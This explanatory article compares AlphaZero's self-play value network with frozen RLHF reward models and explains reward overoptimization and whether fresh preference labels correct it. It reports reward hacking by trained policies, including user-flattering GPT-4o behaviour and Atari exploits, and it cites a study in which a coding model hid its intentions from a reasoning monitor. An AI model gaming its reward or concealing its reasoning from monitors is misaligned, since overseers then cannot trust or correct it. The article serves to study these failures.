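# Why self-play value networks are rarely exploited in training and frozen RLHF reward models are

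## How game evaluators and reward models are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the policy, by trial and reward. The policy acts, some process scores the result, and an optimizer adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. In many modern systems, a neural network called an evaluator produces the score or a forecast of it. Every evaluator makes errors, and optimization pushes the policy towards behaviour that the evaluator overrates. Behaviour that has a high score but low true quality is called an exploit.

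Game programs and language models can both spend long periods optimizing against a learned evaluator, with different results. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and the game programs modelled on it learn to evaluate board positions and use those evaluations to choose moves over millions of games. When the evaluator misjudges a position, the program seldom benefits from the error for long. Chatbots and other language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the evaluator is a reward model that imitates human preferences between responses. When developers train the reward model once and then freeze it, the language model often ends up producing text that scores well but serves its readers badly. Researchers disagree about why the results differ and whether retraining the reward model would remove the difference. Much of the disagreement is about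 details of the two training loops.

### One cycle of AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game. Each network started from random weights and learned only from self-play, games in which the program played both sides.

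AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and outputs p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates the game's result from that position. The part of the network that computes v is called the value head, and it is AlphaZero's evaluator. In general, a value network predicts the result a policy will get from a given point onwards.

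AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move instead of playing directly from p. The search explores possible continuations of the game. Each simulated line starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability under p and a high average value. When the line reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position and the search carries the value back up. The program then converts the number of times the search tried each move from the current position into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the search looks ahead.

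The program then picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game is over. It scores the final position by the rules of the game, without any learned component, and sets z to −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. z is an outcome label, meaning a training label computed from the game's actual result.

Finally, the optimizer adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

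ℓ = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the result. If v was 0.8 in a position from which the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, whereas a prediction of −0.8 would have given 0.04. The second term moves p towards the search probabilities π, so that the network's initial move probabilities gradually come to reflect what the search found. The third term keeps the weights small, and the constant c sets its strength.

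AlphaZero uses the updated weights immediately to generate the next games. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only after winning 55% of its games against the best earlier one. Silver and colleagues dropped that test. They trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion engine of the time, after about four hours of training, and the final version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

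The value head therefore influences the data that later corrects it. If v is too high for some type of position, the search steers towards such positions, the games pass through them, and the results go into the loss.

### The RLHF pipeline

No set of rules determines whether an explanation is clear or a summary is fair, so RLHF uses a learned reward model instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for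 the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

A preference label records a choice. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

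Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. The rater should pick a response that leads by 1 point about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points about 88% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the collected pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's wherever its lead is too small or negative. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. The score therefore has no natural zero, unlike a game's value, which is zero for a draw.

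The reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Developers commonly train it for only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

In the last step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

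In this formula, π is the policy, not AlphaZero's search probabilities, and π₀ is the language model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that the current policy writes, measured in nats. If a typical response is about 20 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original model, the divergence is about 3 nats. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, a policy that maximizes the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. In most implementations, the optimizer receives the score once, at the end of the response, but applies the KL penalty at each token (a word or part of a word).

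In the simplest version of this pipeline, the reward model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Developers can also collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs and refit the reward model, either in rounds (iterated RLHF) or after every small batch of labels (online RLHF).

### Predicting a reward and defining one

AlphaZero's value head and the reward model are both neural networks that take a position or a text as input and output a number, and both systems steer the policy toward high outputs. The value head predicts the game's outcome, which the rules will later determine, whereas the reward model's output is itself the quantity being maximized. Lambert describes the reward model as filling the role of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train it on human preferences and control it.

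RLHF often includes a value network too, which makes the comparison easy to get wrong. The standard algorithm for the last step has long been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, capped updates. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual reward and the critic's prediction determines which tokens PPO makes more likely. The critic's training targets come from the current policy's responses, so they change as the policy changes. New data therefore corrects the critic throughout training, as it does AlphaZero's value head.

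Training only ever corrects the critic towards the reward model's scores, less the KL penalty. Suppose a reward model overrates long, confident answers and gives 0.9 to one that deserves 0.2. If the critic had predicted 0.5, the next update would, leaving the KL penalty aside, move its prediction towards 0.9, further from the answer's true quality. A perfect critic would predict all of the reward model's errors. Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. When a reward model supplies those scores, GRPO treats its errors as correct scores, as PPO does.

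| | AlphaZero's value head | PPO critic in RLHF | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Forecast of the game's result | Forecast of the remaining reward | The reward itself |
| Source of its labels | The rules of the game | The reward model's scores, less the KL penalty | Human choices between responses |
| New labels while the policy trains | Yes | Yes | No |

The counterpart of the frozen reward model in Go is therefore the rulebook, since both define success and stay fixed during training. Freezing the rulebook is harmless because the rules define what winning is. The reward model is an estimate from a limited number of human choices, so it can be wrong about which of two answers people would prefer, which makes freezing it risky. This leaves the question of why errors in the value head, which is also learned, tend to be corrected during ordinary training, while errors in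 the reward model remain and training pushes the policy toward them.

### The first careful measurement of overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which does worse on new examples than on its training examples, an overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts. The problem is what the score measures, as Lambert explains in the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. The slides give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which had been trained partly on a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to endorse almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial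 comparisons had preferred it to the previous version.

Measuring the effect requires some access to true quality, and asking people to judge outputs throughout many training runs costs too much. In 2022, Anthropic researchers used a partial substitute. They split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two reward models. According to Lambert, after about 150,000 samples, gains in that model's scores no longer came with gains in the held-out model's scores.

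Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model. The researchers took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality of responses. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against a frozen proxy and scored the results with both models. Because the gold model could score any number of responses, they could track this stand-in for true quality throughout the run.

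"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimizing against a proxy reward model. The first is reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The second is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score (from the reward model that stands in for human judgment) of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (at 30,000 responses the gold score for this one was back above 0.5), and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. Since best-of-n involves no critic, its failures come from the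 reward model alone.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set R to 0 at the start and fitted one curve to each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the methods. In both curves, α controls the initial gain and β controls the later loss.

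For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β with a value of α²/4β. It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a value of βd. It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the paper notes that it probably fails near the origin.

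With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing among about 147 responses. The gold score falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, by which point the extra sampling has raised the proxy score but lost a third of the real gain. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or 7.4 nats. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gold score there is 1.79.

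The experimental results resembled that last comparison: larger proxies had smaller β, while α in the reinforcement learning runs hardly depended on size. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment to n = 60,000.

If a proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but it would still raise the true score. Because true quality instead falls, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training set, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This explanation is an interpretation of β, not a separate measurement. Labelling the policy's new responses would address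 this kind of error.

The KL penalty is popular, but strengthening it only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. It did not raise the curve, so its effect on the gold score was like that of ending the run early. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these algorithms, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

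KL divergence has worked less well as a measure of how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues cautioned against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, then proved that the formula for best-of-n's divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is very improbable, as with long texts, so the best-of-n curve is most open to doubt for prompts with short answers. The risk at a given divergence also differs between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter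 model was severely overoptimized at divergences that a smaller and a larger model from the same family reached without immediate collapse.

A likely reason is that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a constraint that keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Under the KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only near the starting policy. The constraint avoided overoptimization at larger divergences, which fits the idea that unfamiliar responses cause the gold score to decline.

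The 2022 study found that more comparisons help but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, optimization resembles picking the best of many draws from a bell curve, where the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. This explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to d. It also means that the best achievable gain from M comparisons grows roughly as √log M. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fitted well. Over that range, the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, but √log M grows by only about 40%. All their comparisons came from the starting policy, and they tested best-of-n and a related reweighting method instead of training a policy, so the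 rule does not show what the same number of labels would achieve if developers collected them as the policy changed.

The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern in creative writing, using judges that state a verdict in words instead of giving a score. With judges that reason before the verdict, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one with 4 billion at around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded window ended at about step 460. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the first is measured in nats of divergence and the second in training steps, and a larger policy may diverge more per step.

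Raychev and colleagues also found that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how useful a judge is in training. The reasoning judges were more accurate on such a set than judges that gave only a verdict, yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The verdict-only judges were also trained by a different method, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference. In one comparison, a policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The data in that run was on-policy, meaning that the current policy wrote new responses for the judge at every step. The judge's weights stayed fixed, and new responses without new labels from the gold model did not prevent the fall.

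## The view that fresh results keep an evaluator accurate

One explanation for the difference is that a self-play value network keeps receiving labels for the policy's current behavior, while a frozen reward model does not. On this view, overoptimization results mostly from stale data, and developers can address it by collecting preferences on the policy's latest outputs and refitting the reward model. If so, exploits should appear when labelling stops and fade when it resumes.

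### How play corrects an overrated position

When AlphaZero overrates a position, it plays toward it more often, and the defeats that follow lower the position's estimated value until the search stops favouring it. Errors that make a position more attractive lead to more games through it, so the program collects more evidence against them.

A small example shows the timing. A player always takes the higher-rated of two options. Option A is worth 0.2 on average, and the evaluator rates it 0.2. Option B is worth −0.6, but the evaluator rates it 0.8. After each batch of games, training moves the chosen option's rating a tenth of the way towards the batch's mean result, which for simplicity always equals the option's true worth.

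The player starts with B. Its rating falls from 0.8 to 0.66, 0.53, 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and, after the sixth batch, 0.14, which is below A's rating. The player then switches to A and stays there, because A's results agree with its rating. The error lowered the player's results by 0.8 per batch for six batches. With a frozen evaluator, B's rating stays at 0.8 and the player keeps choosing B indefinitely.

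B's rating stops at 0.14, still 0.74 too high, because the player no longer tries B. B loses its lead once 0.9ⁿ × e < g, where n is the number of batches, e is the amount by which the evaluator initially overrates B, and g is the true gap between A and B. If B were worth 0.12, only slightly less than A, the switch would take 21 batches instead of six. Errors that cause small losses can therefore last longer than errors that cause large ones, although in this example their total loss is smaller.

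Fresh results may not correct an underrated option, though, because the player may never try it. Suppose a third option is worth 0.5, making it the best of the three, but is rated 0.1. The player never picks it, so no result ever raises its rating. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes the same asymmetry in human learning, known as the hot stove effect. Psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger keeps away and never finds out. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* (artint.info) explains that bad luck can have the same effect on a learning program. A good action that does badly at first may get an estimate so low that the program never tries it again. The usual remedy is exploration, such as sometimes choosing a random action. AlphaZero's search also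 favours moves with few visits.

This asymmetry is fairly helpful for limiting exploits, because a policy can exploit only behaviour that the evaluator overrates, and it tries that behaviour most. When the evaluator underrates a behaviour, the policy misses opportunities but cannot exploit the error.

The correction depends on labels from outside the evaluator. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this correction "corrective feedback" and shows that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, does not necessarily benefit from it. Q-learning trains a network on targets that include the network's own estimate of later rewards, so an error in one estimate can pass into the target for another. AlphaZero's value head trains on the final results of games, which contain no such estimates.

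DeepMind's work on Go offers some evidence that the mechanism works at scale. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, persistently misjudged some positions, errors its developers called delusions. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, project leader David Silver recalls starting from 100 such positions. AlphaZero eventually evaluated all 100 correctly without any training aimed at them. When the team restarted the algorithm from new random weights, it fixed the same errors in roughly the same order. Peter Doggers's *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* reports the general lesson Silver drew in a podcast interview, that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to give it the ability to correct them itself.

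This is a recollection from an interview, and positions chosen in advance cannot reveal new errors that AlphaZero may have developed. The recollection also does not isolate the effect of fresh results, since search and changing opponents may also have helped correct the evaluator.

### Why a frozen evaluator's error can grow

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let μ be the distribution of responses on which developers trained the reward model, r̂(y) the model's score for a response y and r*(y) its true quality. The mean squared error on the training distribution is

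ε² = E_μ[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

Training makes ε² small, but the policy π will write some responses more often than they occur in μ. Suppose that no response is more than C times as likely under π as under μ. Then

E_π[(r̂ − r*)²] = E_μ[(π/μ)(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ C · ε²

So the mean squared error can grow by a factor of C, and its square root by √C, even though the reward model has not changed.

For best-of-n sampling, C = n, because a response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its mean squared error is 0.01. With n = 64, the limit on the mean squared error rises to 0.64. That corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.8, which would make the score almost useless.

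This is an upper limit, but a reward model can come close to it. Suppose it scores 63 of every 64 responses exactly right and overrates the other by 0.8, enough to beat all the rest. Its root-mean-square error over ordinary responses is 0.1, and checking a random response would reveal a mistake less than 2% of the time. But a sample of 64 contains at least one overrated response about 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it. The root-mean-square error on the selected responses is about 0.64.

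*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n's shortfall from a good comparison policy can contain a term that grows as √(n · ε²), and constructs cases where the shortfall itself grows at that rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Better selection methods help, but for any method that relies on a fixed reward model and samples from a fixed starting policy, there are cases where the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where C is now an average ratio instead of a maximum.

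But stale labels do not make collapse inevitable. Huang and colleagues also present a selection method that limits how strongly a high score can favour rare responses. Its guarantee does not weaken as n grows, and in their experiments, which included school mathematics problems, its accuracy held up where best-of-n's declined. A cautious optimizer can therefore avoid the worst of overoptimization without new labels, but it cannot guarantee a result better than the reward model's accuracy allows.

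New labels can raise that limit. If developers refit the reward model on π's own responses, π becomes the training distribution and the ratio returns to 1. Suppose the policy then moves in steps that at most double the probability of any response, with a refit after each step. Six steps allow a total ratio of 2⁶ = 64. If every refit brings the error on the latest responses back to 0.1, the error within a step never exceeds √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14, compared with a bound of 0.8 for the frozen model. Refits may not bring the error back to 0.1, because later responses may be harder to judge and raters may miss their flaws.

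### The same problem in imitation learning

Robotics researchers had already studied a closely related problem. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Its own mistakes then take it into situations the expert never entered, where it has no examples to copy.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a known bound on the effect of a program's mistakes. If the program errs in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters, its extra penalty over T steps can reach T²ε. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to further failures until the end. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that did not compound would add a penalty of about 0.1.

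Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct action, and the program trains on all the examples collected so far before acting again. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does almost as well in the situations it reaches as the best single policy could do on all the data collected. The program's shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited loss in performance.

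The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. A program trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that copied its play often got stuck right against one. DAgger added those situations to the training set, and the program learned to get out of them. In both games, more labels helped when they covered situations that the program itself reached.

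The theorem is about imitation, so it applies to RLHF only by analogy, with the reward model as the learner and the rater as the expert. It requires the expert to give the right answer in every situation the program reaches. It also requires the learner to be able to fit the old and new data together, which is a reason to keep earlier comparisons when refitting a reward model. The guarantee is for the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, so someone has to test the policies from different rounds.

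### Stopping the labels in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without showing them the score. Raters compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent learned from the reward model. All three processes ran at the same time, so new clips showed the agent's current behaviour.

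Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human raters, and it provided 700 labels for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games. The agents with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. They conclude that feedback has to continue during training.

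This comparison isolates the effect of timing well, because both versions had the same number of labels, but it is an extreme case. The agents acted almost at random at the start of training, so the early clips contained little competent play. A language model entering RLHF can already write reasonable answers, so its first set of comparisons should cover more of what it will do later.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a different test on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated an expert player's recorded games and then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed within each round. Between rounds, a program with access to the game's score labelled new pairs of roughly 1.7-second clips, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far. Of the 6,800 labels in the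 full schedule, 500 came at the start and the rest were spread over the run at a decreasing rate. Even if no clip appeared twice, the labelled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's steps, so any correction came from a small sample of its behaviour.

The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than those trained with continuing labels. This was despite a finished reward model that should have made the task easier, since it had already been trained on all 6,800 labels, more than the original agent's reward model had for most of its training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse, and the reward model's score rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

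Ibarz and colleagues trace these exploits to timing. The reward model matched the game's score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and some games let an agent exploit badly timed rewards. For example, a model that gives reward slightly too early could reward an agent for repeatedly approaching a prize without taking it. When labelling continues, the annotator sees clips of such behaviour as soon as it becomes common, and the next reward model can give it a lower score.

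The paper reports "persistent reward hacking" only "when the preference feedback was frozen". Continuing labels stopped exploits from lasting, though some still appeared. While labels continued, the true score sometimes dropped for a time as the reward model's score rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Those episodes resemble the six batches in the toy example, in which the player loses until enough results have come in.

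However, the frozen runs differed from the continuing runs in more than the supply of labels. They also used a new agent, so some of the failures may come from using the reward model on a policy other than the one that helped produce its data.

### Accuracy near the current policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained agents and reward models together, then froze the reward models and used them to train new agents from random starting points. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained between collections of clips while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training between collections produced better original agents but worse new ones.

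McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the mix of clips in the training data may explain this. With eight million training steps, nearly all the clips showed successful running, whereas with one million they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A new agent starts by moving at random, and a reward model trained mostly on good running has little information about how to get from random movement to running. However, a similar change in a simpler grid environment did not clearly make the failures worse. In another grid experiment, averaging five reward models prevented the failures, apparently because the average gave falsely high rewards to fewer unfamiliar states.

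These results fit the density-ratio argument, since a new agent's behaviour can be very unlike the final training data. They also suggest that continuing correction keeps the reward model accurate only around the policy being trained. That is enough to train that policy, but the finished reward model may be inaccurate if a developer reuses it for a different one.

Updating a reward function with fresh comparisons does sometimes work. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from hand-written reward functions with known flaws. One rewarded high average speed on a motorway, and the self-driving cars blocked the slip road to stop other vehicles merging. The researchers trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with that of a reference policy, learned a correction from the comparisons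 and repeated the process. In all four test environments, the repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy.

They then optimized policies against the final rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic task and a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, but it eventually deteriorated in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient. This kind of repair therefore doesn't always produce a reward that withstands further optimization.

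The choice of comparisons also mattered. A rival method that compared only the policy's own attempts with one another did worse, even with many labels. If the player in the toy example plays only option B, the game results still show that B loses. But a rater who compares two games of B can only say which was better, and would also need a game of A to judge that B is a bad choice. In RLHF, comparing the latest outputs with one another may therefore not be enough when they all share the same flaw.

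### Small systems and simulated raters

Most of the experimental evidence for continuing correction comes from small systems. The reward model in the 2018 Atari study had four convolutional layers (layers that detect local patterns in an image) with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions at each step, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. A language model's possible exploits are therefore far more varied, so a few thousand comparisons may miss more of them. Studies of repeated retraining in language models are a more direct test.

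Most of the labels also came from programs that knew the true reward. Such a program can judge a new exploit as reliably as ordinary play, which the DAgger analysis requires of its expert. Ibarz and colleagues also ran some experiments with human annotators, who labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The agents did about as well as with simulated labels in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

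Random mistakes in 5% to 10% of the human labels account for part of the gap. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators also cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the resulting reward models sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit after the restart. The annotators were still labelling new clips throughout these runs.

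## The view that retraining only moves the exploit

Some researchers doubt that fresh labels would be enough even if every label were right. Language allows so many different responses that a reward model refitted to mark down one bad habit will still overrate others, and further training will lead the policy to them. On this view, new exploits should appear after each refit, even when the new reward model passes the usual tests.

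### Many errors, repaired one at a time

A low average error limits how badly a policy can do, but the limit is useful only when there are few possible responses. Let ε² again be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and suppose every possible response has probability at least m under that distribution. A single response's squared error, multiplied by its probability, cannot exceed ε², so the error on any response is at most ε/√m. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response then falls short of the best choice by at most 2ε/√m.

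With 100 equally likely responses and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.2. With 10,000 responses the limit rises to 2, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. A 50-word answer with only two plausible options for each word has about 10¹⁵ versions. Keeping the limit at 0.2 would then require an ε of about three billionths.

That calculation allows for large errors but doesn't explain how they arise. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, fitting the reward model pushes the third option's score above the first's without limit, and a policy that maximizes the score chooses the third option, whose true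 value is 0. The reward model still ranks the common pair correctly, so the mistake would barely affect its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of comparisons.

A few more comparisons between the first and third options would fix this, as the fresh-labels view predicts. But if there are 10 rare options, each compared once with the best one, the chance that at least one falsely wins is 96%. With 1,000 rare options, about 270 would falsely win. If each refit corrected only the option the policy currently favoured, the policy would then switch to another false winner, and correcting them all would take about 270 rounds.

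This extension treats the errors as unrelated, which is too pessimistic for a neural network. Training on labels that mark down one padded answer should also lower the scores of other padded answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many distinct exploits there are and how far each correction generalizes.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a more general result by Skalse and colleagues that in any environment, and for any true reward, no non-trivial substitute is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation. The theorem does not establish how often exploitation happens. Karwowski and colleagues estimated this in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, by optimizing policies harder and harder against imperfect rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, but a policy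 has far more options in language than in a grid.

### What test accuracy misses

Developers usually check a refitted reward model by counting how often it agrees with held-out preference labels. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each as the gold model for the other nine. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the other model and measured its gain in gold-model score as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

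Testing on responses from the model that was about to be trained did not reliably help. The correlation rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO and fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. For PPO, the most informative test pairs paired a highly ranked response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards highly ranked responses. Even a well-chosen test set comes from the policy before optimization, so it may contain few of the exploits that appear later.

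Evidence is mixed on whether a stronger optimizer will find the remaining errors. Optimizing longer against one reward model clearly does more damage, but using a larger policy does not always. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for the larger policy as for the smaller one.

There is better evidence that policies adapt to repairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well at first, but when the researchers made its verdicts part of the training reward, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on exploiting the environment.

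### A reward model retrained on its own exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair aimed at known exploits. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks whose results no program can check. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step.

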